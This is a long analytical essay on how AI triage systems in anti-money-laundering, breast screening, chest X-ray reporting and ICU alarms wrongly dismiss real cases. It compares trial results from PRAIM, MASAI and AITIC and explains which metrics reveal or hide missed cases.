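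On synthetic alerts, 98% of the citations were valid, but the F1 score for escalation was only 0.62. With that score, the system could have failed to escalate between 0% and 55% of the alerts that deserved it, though it may have marked some of those for monitoring instead of dismissing them. Good citations make a dismissal easier to audit, but it can still be wrong. *TRACK* (2026), which describes another laundering detector, warns that synthetic labels may not reflect the noise and reporting delays of working systems, so results like these need checking at each bank.

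*Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) acknowledges misses more openly than most papers. In one of its hypothetical scenarios, fixed rules would raise about 533,000 alerts a day. At 20 minutes an alert and six working hours a day, reading them would take nearly 30,000 analysts. The paper instead proposes a model that picks out the few alerts most likely to involve laundering, but doesn't claim that this would find most laundering. It relies on outside tips, information from other institutions and audits to find the rest, though whether those would find much is untested.

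### Learning from confirmed cases and unlabelled ones

Positive-unlabelled learning trains a model on confirmed frauds and cases whose status is unknown, so the model doesn't have to treat every uninvestigated customer as innocent. *Tax Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Bourazas, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to Greek energy firms, where the tax authority has audited only some firms and an audit can also miss fraud.

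Suppose a firm has a probability *p* of being fraudulent, and the authority fails to confirm a share η (eta) of all frauds. If it never confirms an innocent firm by mistake, then:

**chance that the firm is a confirmed fraud = (1 − η) × p**

If η is one-third, a firm with a 30% chance of being fraudulent has only a 20% chance of appearing in the records as a confirmed fraud. A model that treated all other firms as innocent would estimate the firm's risk at 20%, and dividing by 1 − η would correct this to 30%. The correction raises every firm's estimated risk by the same factor, so it changes the estimated number of hidden frauds but not which firms look riskiest.

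The share of frauds that the authority misses, η, is unknown. A 20% rate of confirmed fraud could mean that 20% of such firms are fraudulent and the authority catches them all, or that 40% are and it catches half. A group of firms that are almost certainly all fraudulent would help, because the share of them that the authority had confirmed would be close to 1 − η. Without such a group, it may be hard to estimate η from the data. In an artificial example with 30 frauds, 10 of them hidden, η was about 0.33. Bourazas and colleagues' model estimated it at 0.23, almost the same as its starting assumption of 0.24.

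The method also usually assumes that confirmed frauds are a random sample of all frauds. Alert systems are likely to break this assumption, because investigators confirm mainly the kinds of crime that the existing rules catch. Suppose two payment patterns are equally risky, but the bank's rules were written for pattern A. In the last row of the table, the model uses the correct overall share of launderers whom the bank has confirmed, which is 42.5%.

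| | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Customers | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Launderers | 100 | 100 |
| Confirmed launderers | 80 | 5 |
| True risk | 1% | 1% |
| Estimated risk after correction | 1.9% | 0.1% |

The estimated total of 200 launderers is right, but the model rates customers with pattern B as 16 times safer than those with pattern A. An AI that used these scores would dismiss alerts about the launderers whom the bank already tended to miss.

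The Greek results are encouraging but cover few firms. The tax authority had already reinspected two of the six firms that the model ranked highest and found both non-compliant, and it selected the other four for inspection. Inspecting only the highest-ranked firms can confirm that the model finds fraud, but it can't show how much fraud remains among the low-ranked firms.

### How much testing to require

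U.S. enforcement documents show what supervisors expect. According to the U.S. Department of Justice facts on U.S. Bank, managers should test alert thresholds, document why they suit the bank's risks, have someone independent validate the software, and employ enough staff for the volume of transactions. In the Department's complaint, the government also sought two years of annual meetings where the bank would describe its independent testing, including reviews of how it generated, investigated and resolved alerts. In 2024, FinCEN faulted TD Bank for not testing whether its monitoring covered its risks.

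These documents describe the rules in force when they were written, and supervisors may since have added rules for AI. The expectations listed here do not specify a sample size or an acceptable miss rate. They apply naturally to an AI that closes alerts because, like a threshold, it determines which activity people investigate.

The Wolfsberg Group thinks banks already raise too many alerts because they fear missing suspicious activity. In its view, banks keep unproductive rules so that a new system will catch everything that ever led to a suspicious activity report (SAR), and they file "defensive" SARs to protect themselves from regulators. The authorities then receive more reports than they can analyse. The group would accept a new system that missed some past cases if it helped a bank find more valuable ones.

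That is consistent with the break-even rule, because missing a report that nobody would have used does little harm. But banks rarely hear which reports the police found useful, and they save money when they raise fewer alerts, so they have an incentive to assume the lost reports were worthless. The group itself says banks should regularly test any monitoring they have dropped, to confirm it wasn't catching anything important.

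The group is more doubtful about ordinary below-threshold tests, arguing that lowering a threshold by about 10% is unlikely to reveal much. U.S. Bank's 2009 tests suggest otherwise, since more than a third of the cases they covered, all less than 10% outside the limits, led to a SAR. TD Bank's experience supports the group, since no small change to a threshold would have uncovered payments that the software never examined.

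The group also suggests reviewing SARs that began with another source, such as a worried employee, and asking why the software raised no alert. Employees at both banks had raised concerns. At TD Bank, a branch manager told his superiors that his tellers were uncomfortable handling the transactions of a man who laundered more than $470 million through the bank. At U.S. Bank, the consultant reviewed employees' warnings about Western Union transfers that nobody had investigated, and concluded that the bank had failed to file about 77 SARs.

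The Wolfsberg Group also wants regulators to stop expecting banks to run an old and a new monitoring system side by side during a changeover. Running both is expensive and can't reveal cases that both systems miss. But it gives the bank a list of alerts that the old system raised and the new one dismissed, and analysts could investigate a random sample of them before the bank switches the old system off.

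## Medical screening without a human reading

When breast screening misses a growing cancer, doctors usually diagnose it within a few years, so researchers can count at least some of the wrong dismissals. A bank, by contrast, may never learn that it cleared a money launderer. Researchers have also run large trials of AI that decides how many radiologists read a scan, including one in which the AI could decide that no radiologist would read it.

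### Two readers, one or none

Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. In Germany, both look independently at four images, two of each breast. If either sees something suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* cites a meta-analysis in which a second reader found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women. Even with two readers, German screening found only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

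In breast screening, an AI can prompt a radiologist to look again at a mammogram they have called normal. If it fails to, the woman still has the usual two readings. It can also replace one of the two radiologists, leaving the other to catch what it misses. Or it can report low-risk mammograms as normal with no radiologist involved. A missed cancer then goes undetected until the woman notices symptoms or returns for her next screening, two years later in Spain and three in Britain. This last use saves the most work because more than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer (*A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*).

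### Prompts to look again

The German PRAIM study followed 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023 (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Vara's AI software tagged 57% of their scans "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. A separate model, called the safety net, picked out the most suspicious 1.5%.

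The safety net showed no alert at first, so that radiologists would form their own view. If a radiologist judged a scan it had flagged to be unsuspicious, the software showed an alert and marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist could accept or reject the alert. Only radiologists who used Vara's viewer saw the tags and alerts. The AI group was the 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two radiologists used that viewer.

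In this group, the software showed alerts on 2,233 scans, and radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one cancer for every 11 alerts shown. Those cancers made up 12% of all cancers found in the group. Eisemann and colleagues say radiologists would otherwise have missed them all. That may be slightly overstated, because the alert followed one radiologist's reading and the other radiologist may have flagged some of the same scans.

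Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and it will take two to three years of follow-up to learn how many of those women had cancer. Of the 204 cancers, 61 were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never cause harm. This method led to fewer than two false recalls per cancer found.

A smaller British study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, supports the same conclusion. Routine screening of 10,889 women in Aberdeen found 106 cancers, and AI support led to the diagnosis of 11 more.

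### Cancers among scans tagged "normal"

Radiologists in PRAIM also found cancers in scans that the AI had tagged as normal. The software scored every woman's scan, including those in the control group, where neither radiologist used Vara's viewer. This makes it possible to compare how radiologists in the two groups handled scans tagged as normal.

| Scans tagged "normal" | AI group | Control group |
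|---|---:|---:|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Women recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 10,000 scans | 1.3 | 2.3 |

At the control group's rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found about 36 cancers instead of 20. The tag may have made them less careful, as wrong "normal" results did in the planted-error studies. But then they should also have sent fewer of these scans to a consensus conference, and they sent slightly more. The gap is also near the limit of what chance could produce.

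The bigger problem is that the radiologists chose which viewer to use for each scan. Some read the normal-tagged scans in Vara's viewer, which had a tab for reading them one after another, then switched to their ordinary software for the rest. They did this because, for most of the study, Vara's viewer couldn't enlarge all four images together, and marks made in one program didn't display properly in another at the consensus conference.

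A radiologist who noticed something odd on a normal-tagged scan therefore had a reason to report it in the ordinary viewer. If the other radiologist also used the ordinary viewer, the scan and any cancer on it counted towards the control group. This alone could make the tag look harmful, but nobody has shown how often it happened.

The comparison between the groups also partly reflects who was reading, because some radiologists hardly ever used Vara's viewer. For 59% of women in the AI group, only one of the two radiologists used the viewer, and the one who couldn't see the tag may have found some of the 20 cancers. Some radiologists in the control group may have seen the tag in the worklist before switching software. The comparison therefore can't show whether the tag caused anyone to miss a cancer.

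Reading times don't settle the matter either. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged normal, 30 seconds on scans with no tag and 99 seconds on safety-net scans. Many of the scans tagged normal were probably easy. The researchers could time readings only in Vara's viewer, so they don't know how fast radiologists would have read those scans without the tag.

For their main results, Eisemann and colleagues gave more weight to scans that were about equally likely to be in either group, based on the AI's tag and which radiologists read them. After this adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, and they recalled slightly fewer women in the AI group. The counts of 20 and 25 are not adjusted in this way.

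Even if the tag caused the whole shortfall of 16 cancers, the safety net's 204 would far outweigh it. But a programme could keep the safety net without the tag by showing radiologists the alerts and hiding the tags.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated the results if nobody had read the normal-tagged scans. Radiologists would have had 57% less to read, and recalls would have been 15% lower. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% above the control group's, compared with 17.6% when radiologists read everything. It barely falls because the AI group would have lost only the 20 cancers found in normal-tagged scans and kept those that the safety net found. Comparing AI-supported reading, safety net included, with unaided reading therefore doesn't show how many cancers would be missed by dismissing scans.

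In the AI group, radiologists made 1,885 false recalls among the scans tagged normal, or 94 for each cancer they found in them. Under the European ratio that Fan and colleagues derived, finding a cancer is worth 111 false recalls, so reading these scans did slightly more good than harm. But at an average of 39 seconds a reading, two radiologists together spent about 170 hours on these scans for each cancer they found. A country short of radiologists might find more cancers by using those hours elsewhere.

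### MASAI: one reader instead of two

The Swedish MASAI trial avoids PRAIM's selection problem because a computer randomly assigned women to an AI group or a control group. In the AI group, software called Transpara scored each scan from 1 to 10 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). Two radiologists read the 7% of scans that scored 10, and one radiologist read almost all the others. The software could also mark suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or higher. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan without AI.

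The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which include the silent misses that matter most. *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (ecancer, 2026) gives the totals for each group.

| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---:|---:|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| False recalls | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
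| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The researchers decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in exchange for less reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ratio of interval cancer rates between the groups was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial therefore makes an increase of more than 18% unlikely. It doesn't establish the 12% reduction that ecancer reports, because a difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance.

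The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Even at the favourable end of the confidence interval, it would have had about 33 fewer, less than half the number of extra cancers found. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have been found at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat, and others might never have caused harm. Carcinoma in situ accounted for 23 of the 76.

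MASAI is good evidence that AI can let a programme drop the second reader for most scans, but it didn't test dropping both readers. Gommers said in ecancer's article that the method "still requires at least one human radiologist". An earlier analysis by Lång and colleagues indicates what the remaining reader contributed by breaking down the cancers found in the AI group among the trial's first 80,000 women.

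| AI score | Scans | Readers | Cancers found | Cancers per 10,000 scans |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 47 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 723 |

If nobody had read the scans that scored 1 to 7, the programme would have missed six of its 244 cancers and saved about two-thirds of the readings it still needed. Raising the threshold to leave scores of 8 and 9 unread as well would have missed another 30 cancers, and the additional saving would have been only about a fifth as large.

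A more careful reader might have found more than six cancers. Lång and colleagues let radiologists see the scores, expecting them to raise fewer false alarms if they knew a scan was low-risk, but the same knowledge could make them overlook a faint cancer. The count of six also excludes interval cancers. In earlier studies of the same version of Transpara, 45% of interval cancers had scored 10 at the previous screening, and the rest had scored lower.

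Women also tell screening staff things that aren't in the images. Among scans that scored 1 to 9, a quarter of recalls (114 of 440) were for symptoms the woman had reported, such as a lump. A programme that leaves scans unread needs another way to make sure someone acts on these symptoms.

### AITIC: no reader for low-risk scans

AITIC, a trial in Córdoba, Spain, compared an AI strategy that leaves low-risk scans unread with ordinary double reading. According to *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), the researchers applied both strategies to all 31,301 women. Two radiologists therefore read every scan without AI, so no woman's result depended on the AI alone.

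The AI strategy used the same version of Transpara as MASAI. It classified the 19,917 scans with scores of 1 to 7 as normal, and two radiologists read the other 11,384 with AI support. This cut the number of readings by 64%. The AI strategy found 228 cancers, compared with 198 for standard reading. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* gives counts detailed enough to separate the gain from the loss.

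| Which strategy found the cancer? | Cancers |
|---|---:|
| Both | 174 |
| Only the AI strategy | 54 |
| Only standard reading, because the AI strategy left the scan unread | 11 |
| Only standard reading, although radiologists also read the scan with AI support | 13 |
| Total | 252 |

The AI-supported readings found 54 extra cancers but missed 13 that would otherwise have been found, a net gain of 41. Leaving low-risk scans unread missed another 11, which reduced the overall gain to 30. A programme that used AI support for the high-scoring scans and ordinary double reading for the rest would have found 239 cancers. It would also have needed 39,834 more readings than the AI strategy, or about 3,600 for each of the 11 additional cancers.

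Nine of those 11 cancers were in women screened by tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into images of thin slices of the breast. The reported workload reductions imply that the AI strategy left about 9,150 tomosynthesis scans and 10,760 ordinary mammograms unread. These counts make it possible to compare the rates of cancer found in scans that the AI called low-risk across the three studies.

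| Study | Who read the low-risk scans? | Cancers found per 10,000 |
|---|---|---:|
| PRAIM, AI group | Two radiologists, one or both using the AI viewer | 1.3 |
| PRAIM, control group | Two radiologists using ordinary viewers | 2.3 |
| MASAI | One radiologist who saw the AI's score | 2.0 |
| AITIC, ordinary mammograms | Two radiologists without AI | 1.9 |
| AITIC, tomosynthesis | Two radiologists without AI | 9.8 |

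The figures for ordinary mammograms are close, even though the studies used two different AIs in three countries. Tomosynthesis is the exception, perhaps because human readers see more on these scans or because the AI is worse at reading them. Nine cancers are too few for a precise rate, but a programme could leave only ordinary mammograms unread. In AITIC, that would have missed two cancers instead of 11 and still saved about 21,500 readings.

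The AI strategy also recalled more women, 5.5% compared with 4.8%. That is a relative increase of about 15%, which exceeded the limit of 5% the researchers had set. The strategy recalled roughly 220 more women and found 30 more cancers. All its recalls came from the third of scans that radiologists read, so the increase came from how they responded to AI support, not from leaving the other scans unread. Nearly all the extra cancers and recalls came from ordinary mammograms. With tomosynthesis, the detection and recall rates stayed about the same.

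Some of the 54 extra cancers may have been harmless, because the AI strategy found 35% more carcinoma in situ but only 10% more invasive cancer. The 11 lost cancers might include harmless ones too, since most were subtle.

AITIC provides no comparison of interval cancers. Any recall led to further tests, whichever strategy had prompted it, so a cancer that appeared later would be one that both strategies had missed and would count equally against each. The unread scans therefore contained at least 11 cancers, and estimating how many more there were requires other methods. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the researchers want further studies of the legal and safety issues and of AI in tomosynthesis.

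### Chest X-rays that only an AI has read

Hospitals take far more chest X-rays than mammograms, and delays in reading those X-rays are a strong argument for automation. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) gives an estimate of 330,000 X-rays in the United Kingdom that have waited more than 30 days for a report. An AI could report the normal ones within minutes and leave radiologists more time for the others.

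*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 studies of AI that sorts normal X-rays from abnormal ones. The table shows six of these studies. The reviewers had to reconstruct most of the counts from published rates.

| Setting | X-rays | Called normal by the AI | Abnormal X-rays called normal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Danish hospitals | 1,529 | 9% | 10 of 1,100 (0.9%) |
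| South Korean health screening | 5,887 | 43% | 18 of 650 (2.8%) |
| Dutch hospitals | 1,670 | 53% | 18 of 225 (8.0%) |
| Visa screening in the United Arab Emirates | 1,309,443 | 72% | 749 of 19,632 (3.8%) |
| Indian health care | 1,012,851 | 99.8% | 1,011 of 3,033 (33%) |
| Preventive screening in Moscow | 575,549 | 55% | 290 of 260,348 (0.1%) |

The AI in the Danish study missed few abnormal X-rays, but it saved little work because it cleared only 28% of the normal ones and most of the patients had something abnormal. Nash and colleagues describe the same tradeoff in some studies that set the threshold so that the AI caught more than 99% of abnormal X-rays. The AI then cleared only 28% to 67% of the normal ones. Radiologists still had to read every X-ray the AI didn't clear, including its false alarms.

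The Indian system, by contrast, cleared almost every X-ray, including a third of the abnormal ones. But abnormal X-rays were so rare that only one in 1,000 of its "normal" results was wrong.

The Moscow result looks best, but Vasilev's team ran both that study and the review. The study reports no false alarms among more than 315,000 normal X-rays and classes 45% of all the X-rays as abnormal, compared with a usual share of 1% to 20% according to the review. Both figures would make sense if the researchers had counted as abnormal every X-ray the AI flagged. If only 10% of the X-rays were abnormal, the 290 misses would be about 0.5% of the abnormal ones instead of 0.1%, which would still be low.

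Researchers also disagree about what counts as normal. An elderly patient with long-standing lung disease may have an X-ray that looks abnormal but hasn't changed in years. After an operation, some unusual findings are expected and others are urgent. One study that Nash and colleagues discuss separates "normal" X-rays, which show no abnormality, from "unremarkable" ones, which show minor findings that don't matter. With a looser definition, the AI can clear more X-rays, but some of the abnormalities it misses are no longer counted as misses. Vasilev and colleagues found that the studies' lists of abnormalities ranged from nine to 75 categories, so their miss rates aren't directly comparable.

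A correct AI verdict on an X-ray can still mislead a doctor. If a lifelong smoker has a cough and is losing weight, a normal X-ray doesn't rule out cancer, and the patient may still need a CT scan. A radiologist who reads the request can say so in the report. Human readers also catch some of the AI's wrong verdicts. In LungIMPACT, they did so for 22 lung cancer patients whose X-rays nobody would have looked at under autonomous reporting.

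Removing normal X-rays may also affect how radiologists read the others. Nash and colleagues warn that reading only difficult cases is tiring, and that radiologists who rarely see a normal X-ray may lose confidence in calling one normal. Trainees would have fewer normal X-rays to learn from. Hospitals would also lose a routine quality check in which they look for discrepancies between readers' reports. Nash and colleagues suggest having radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays that the AI calls normal, which would help with all of these problems.

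### What regulators allow

Nash and colleagues explain that British law doesn't currently allow an AI to report X-rays alone, because the regulations on medical radiation require a human to sign off each report. The regulations cover medical imaging that uses ionising radiation, so the same rule should apply to mammograms. Even if the government changed the rule, data protection law gives people a right to opt out of significant decisions made only by a machine, so hospitals would still need radiologists for patients who asked for one. Many might ask, since in a survey that Nash and colleagues cite, 80% of respondents supported using AI in radiology but only 5% supported letting it work autonomously.

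In the United States, the FDA's class for triage software does not cover software that dismisses scans. *FDA Clears AI-Powered Triage Platform for Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (Hall, 2026) describes a product the agency cleared in February to flag breast scans that may deserve to move up the worklist. According to RT Medical, as of September 2026 the FDA had not authorised any AI to declare mammograms normal without a radiologist.

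The European Union does allow it. Manufacturers there need a CE mark, which for higher-risk devices requires an assessment by an independent organisation called a notified body. Oxipit received the first CE mark for autonomous reporting of chest X-rays with no abnormality. In breast screening, Vara obtained a certificate in October 2025 for AI that replaces one of the two radiologists. Its September 2026 certificate lets the AI report some mammograms alone, but at least one radiologist must still read every scan that the AI doesn't classify as "clearly normal" (AuntMinnieEurope, *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*).

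A CE mark allows the company to sell the product, but it doesn't require a screening programme to use it. According to MedTech Dive, adoption will depend on each country's guidelines. Germany's programme, for example, follows a binding national guideline, and during PRAIM, two radiologists read every scan as standard procedure.

PRAIM is the largest published study of Vara's software, but The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* reports that it tested AI-supported double reading, not autonomous triage. PRAIM's only figures for unread scans come from a calculation that Eisemann and colleagues made afterwards. MedTech Dive reports that Vara's software handles more than 250,000 screenings a month in Germany. If it cleared 57% of them, as in PRAIM, and nobody read those scans, about 142,000 women a month would get a normal result without a human check.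 At PRAIM's rates, between 18 and 33 of them would have a cancer that radiologists now find.

Vara's system will monitor the AI at each site by tracking changes in mammography equipment, daily performance, cancer detection and recalls, and will return a site to full human reading if any of these goes outside set limits. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when British researchers ran Google's mammography AI on live cases at 12 sites, its scores had shifted enough that they had to reset the threshold. If the threshold isn't reset after such a shift, an AI that clears scans alone could start dismissing many more of them, and monitoring should catch that quickly.

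A gradual rise in missed cancers would be much harder to notice. A typical site in PRAIM screened about 24,000 women a year and found around 150 cancers, a number that chance alone could change by a dozen from year to year. At the AI group's rate, only about two of those cancers would have been on scans the AI had tagged as normal. If the AI's misses doubled to four a year, the site's detection rate would look the same.

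## Which numbers show wrong dismissals

Detection rates can hide misses, and so can the figures organisations usually use to describe AI triage, such as accuracy, alerts removed, time saved or negative predictive value. All of these can look excellent while an AI dismisses a large share of the real cases.

### Headline figures

High accuracy is easy to reach when real cases are rare. The simplest agent that Tsegai and colleagues tested gave the right verdict on 93% of alerts but closed 40% of the attack alerts.

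The number of alerts removed and the hours saved would be the same if the AI picked cases at random. In the worked example, dismissing 9,500 cases at random would miss about 95 real cases instead of 20.

Analysts may think the queue has improved when more attacks are being missed. The two language models that removed about 90% of Canale's false alarms raised the share of real alerts in the queue from 57% to 88%, but the share of all attacks that reached analysts fell from 53% to 37% with one model and 30% with the other.

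Negative predictive value is also close to 100% whenever real cases are rare. Diaz-Perdomo and colleagues describe a Spanish study in which an AI read 346 chest X-rays from an emergency department. The AI found three of the four collapsed lungs, and its negative predictive value was 99.7%. If it had called all 346 X-rays normal, missing all four, its negative predictive value would still have been 98.8%.

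In the same study, another AI looked for fractures in 261 bone X-rays. It found 42 of 48, or 87.5%, but its negative predictive value was only 96.9%. That is lower than the chest X-ray AI's value, even though the bone X-ray AI found a larger share of the real cases, because 18% of the bone X-rays showed a fracture and only about 1% of the chest X-rays showed a collapsed lung. Four collapsed lungs are too few to tell which AI is better at its task. The chest X-ray AI found three of them, and the 95% confidence interval for that share is about 19% to 99%. A negative predictive value like 99.7% does not reflect that uncertainty.

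### Two rates for the same misses

The false-negative rate and the false omission rate count the same misses, but the first divides them by all real cases and the second by all dismissed cases. Someone with a collapsed lung would want the false-negative rate, which is the chance that the AI will miss it, while someone whose X-ray the AI has called normal would want the false omission rate, which is the chance that the AI is wrong. A manager deciding whether to have people reread the dismissed cases also needs the false omission rate, because the break-even rule depends on how likely a dismissed case is to be real.

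One rate can be low while the other is high. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026) tested an AI on 5,037 recorded alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can kill. Experts had judged 71% of the alarms false. The AI could keep an alarm, silence it or defer it for review, and Syed and Yasaei chose its settings to keep the false omission rate under a limit.

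| Limit on the false omission rate | False alarms silenced | Genuine alarms silenced, of 4,323 | False-negative rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 38% | 105 | 2.4% |
| 10% | 88% | 690 | 16.0% |

The total of 4,323 counts each genuine alarm three times because the researchers repeated the test with three versions of the AI. Under the looser limit of 10%, the AI silenced 10,138 alarms. Only 6.8% of those were genuine, but they made up about one in six of all the genuine alarms. The AI silenced more than six times as many genuine alarms under the 10% limit as under the 5% limit. Part of the difference came from four of the 15 test runs, where the AI silenced nothing under the 5% limit because no setting met it with enough statistical confidence.

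A simple formula connects the two rates:

**false-negative rate = false omission rate × dismissal rate / base rate**

In the worked example, this gives 0.21% × 95% / 1%, or 20%. A report needs at least three of the four figures so that readers can work out the fourth. Suppose a vendor reveals only that its AI dismisses 95% of cases and has a false omission rate of 0.21%. A buyer can calculate that the AI wrongly dismisses 20 cases in every 10,000, but not what share of the real cases those are. They are a fifth if the base rate is 1% and four-fifths if it is 0.25%.

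### When the base rate changes

The false omission rate can double without any change in the AI. The table starts with the worked example, then doubles the number of real cases. The last column instead halves the worked example's number of real cases and doubles the AI's chance of missing each one. The AI flags 4.2% of harmless cases throughout.

| | Worked example | Base rate doubles | Base rate halves and the AI gets worse |
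|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Real cases, of 10,000 | 100 | 200 | 50 |
| Real cases dismissed | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| All cases dismissed | 9,500 | 9,424 | 9,548 |
| False-negative rate | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| False omission rate | 0.21% | 0.42% | 0.21% |
| Precision | 16% | 28% | 7% |

A manager who tracked only the false omission rate would worry when the base rate doubled, although the AI was working as well as before. Rereading the dismissed cases would be more worthwhile, because twice as many real cases would be among them, but replacing the AI would be a mistake. The same manager would not notice that the AI had become much worse in the last column.

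The false-negative rate is the better measure of the AI itself, but it stays constant only if the new real cases resemble the old ones. If a new kind of attack causes the increase in real cases, the AI may also miss a larger share of them.

### Counting alerts or incidents

Closing an attack alert hides the attack only if no other alert on it stays open, so Canale counted alerts and attacks separately.

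| Model | Attack alerts closed, of 59 | Attacks left with no alert, of 39 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 31 (53%) | 17 (44%) |
| Gemini 4 | 21 (36%) | 12 (31%) |

The two counts are fairly close here, but in Canale's initial tests of his recommended system, Gemini 4 closed 109 attack alerts without hiding any detected attack. Counting only alerts would have made that system seem far more dangerous than it was.

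The false-negative rate per alert can also understate how many intrusions an AI misses. Suppose an AI keeps every alert from an intrusion like the one that set off about 1,100 at the supercomputing centre, but closes the only alert from each of ten quieter intrusions. It has dismissed 10 of about 1,110 attack alerts, a false-negative rate of 0.9%, but has hidden 10 of the 11 intrusions.

Counting caught incidents can hide both wrong dismissals and delays. An incident counts as caught if any of its alerts survives. All 225 attack alerts in Tsegai's main test came from one staged attack, so even the agent that closed 70% of them had a perfect score by this count. The first surviving alert may also come late. If the AI closes the alert about a break-in and keeps the one about the stolen files, analysts learn of the intruder only after the theft. An incident count should therefore be reported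 with the delay before the first surviving alert.

Gemini 4 wrongly dismissed 12 of the 39 attacks that the detectors had found. The detectors missed another 34, so 46 of the 73 attacks never reached an analyst. The 12 dismissals are the right figure for judging the model, but judging the organisation's defences requires counting all 46.

### Severity and subgroups

A false-negative rate counts every miss equally. Suppose 10 of the 100 real cases in the worked example are severe and do 50 units of harm each, while the other 90 are minor and do one unit each. The total possible harm is then 590 units. The AI misses 20 cases, so its false-negative rate is 20% whichever cases they are. It lets through 3% of the possible harm if all 20 are minor, and 86% if they include all 10 severe cases.

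The weight of 50 is a judgement that others may dispute, so a report should also give the unweighted counts for each severity level. In Tsegai's test, an agent that caught all 220 website probes and missed the other five attack alerts would have a false-negative rate of 2.2%. That is better than AIDA's 3.1%, but the agent would have missed the intruder gaining extra privileges, the most serious step of the attack.

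Results for medical AIs should also be broken down by type of finding. The AI that found three of four collapsed lungs found only 40% of consolidations, areas where fluid or other material fills the lung, as in pneumonia. Its sensitivity across all abnormalities was 64%, compared with 49% for emergency physicians and 84% for an expert radiologist.

An overall rate can also hide a group of patients for whom the AI works badly. In Syed and Yasaei's tests, about 6% of the alarms came without a usable pulse or blood-pressure signal to help confirm what the heart trace showed. They examined this group using a simpler version of their method with a 5% limit. The AI silenced 213 alarms in the group, of which 16 (7.5%) were genuine, compared with 180 of 6,133 (2.9%) where all the signals were present. The overall rate still stayed within the limit. These are false omission rates, so they don't prove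 that the AI was more likely to silence a genuine alarm in this group. Working that out also requires the number of genuine alarms that the AI kept in the group.

Human triage shows why the breakdown is useful. According to *The Norwegian national trauma registry*, 254 of 1,060 severely injured patients in 2023 (24%) arrived at a hospital where no trauma team received them. The rate was 30% for women and 22% for men. Of the 254 patients, 38 died, and 36 of those were over 64. Nearly all of the 38 had injuries from low-energy falls. Older patients are more likely to die of an injury anyway, so the missing team may not explain these deaths. But the breakdown gives hospitals a reason to look harder at older people who fall, which they could not have learned from the overall rate.

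### A score that counts each miss five times

Some evaluations build the greater harm of a miss into a single score. The best-known example comes from a 2015 competition run by PhysioNet, a public archive of medical recordings. *Reducing False Arrhythmia Alarms in the ICU* (Clifford, Silva and colleagues, 2015) sets out its rules. Teams wrote software to silence false alarms about five life-threatening heart rhythms in intensive care, using 1,250 recorded alarms. The score was:

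**(TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + 5 × FN)**

TP is the number of real alarms the software keeps, and TN is the number of false alarms it silences. FP is the number of false alarms it keeps, and FN is the number of real alarms it silences. Without the 5, the score would be ordinary accuracy. Researchers still use the score, and it is the main measure in *Physics-Informed Deep Learning for False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarm Reduction in the ICU* (2026).

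The score works poorly when real cases are rare. The table applies it to the worked example.

| Method | Real cases found, of 100 | False alarms | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The AI | 80 | 420 | 94.8% |
| Dismissing everything | 0 | 0 | 95.2% |
| Flagging everything | 100 | 9,900 | 1.0% |

With a miss weighted five times as heavily as a false alarm, dismissing everything scores higher than the AI, which raises 420 false alarms to find 80 real cases, or slightly more than five for each. The AI would score higher with any weight above about 5.5. An organisation that loses $5,000 from a miss and $10 from a false alarm should use a weight of 500, which gives the AI 48% and dismissing everything 17%.

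This problem doesn't arise with intensive-care alarms because genuine ones are much more common. Of the 482 alarms researchers use to compare ventricular tachycardia systems, 137 are genuine. A system that dismissed every alarm would score only 33%, while the best systems score between 80% and 85%.

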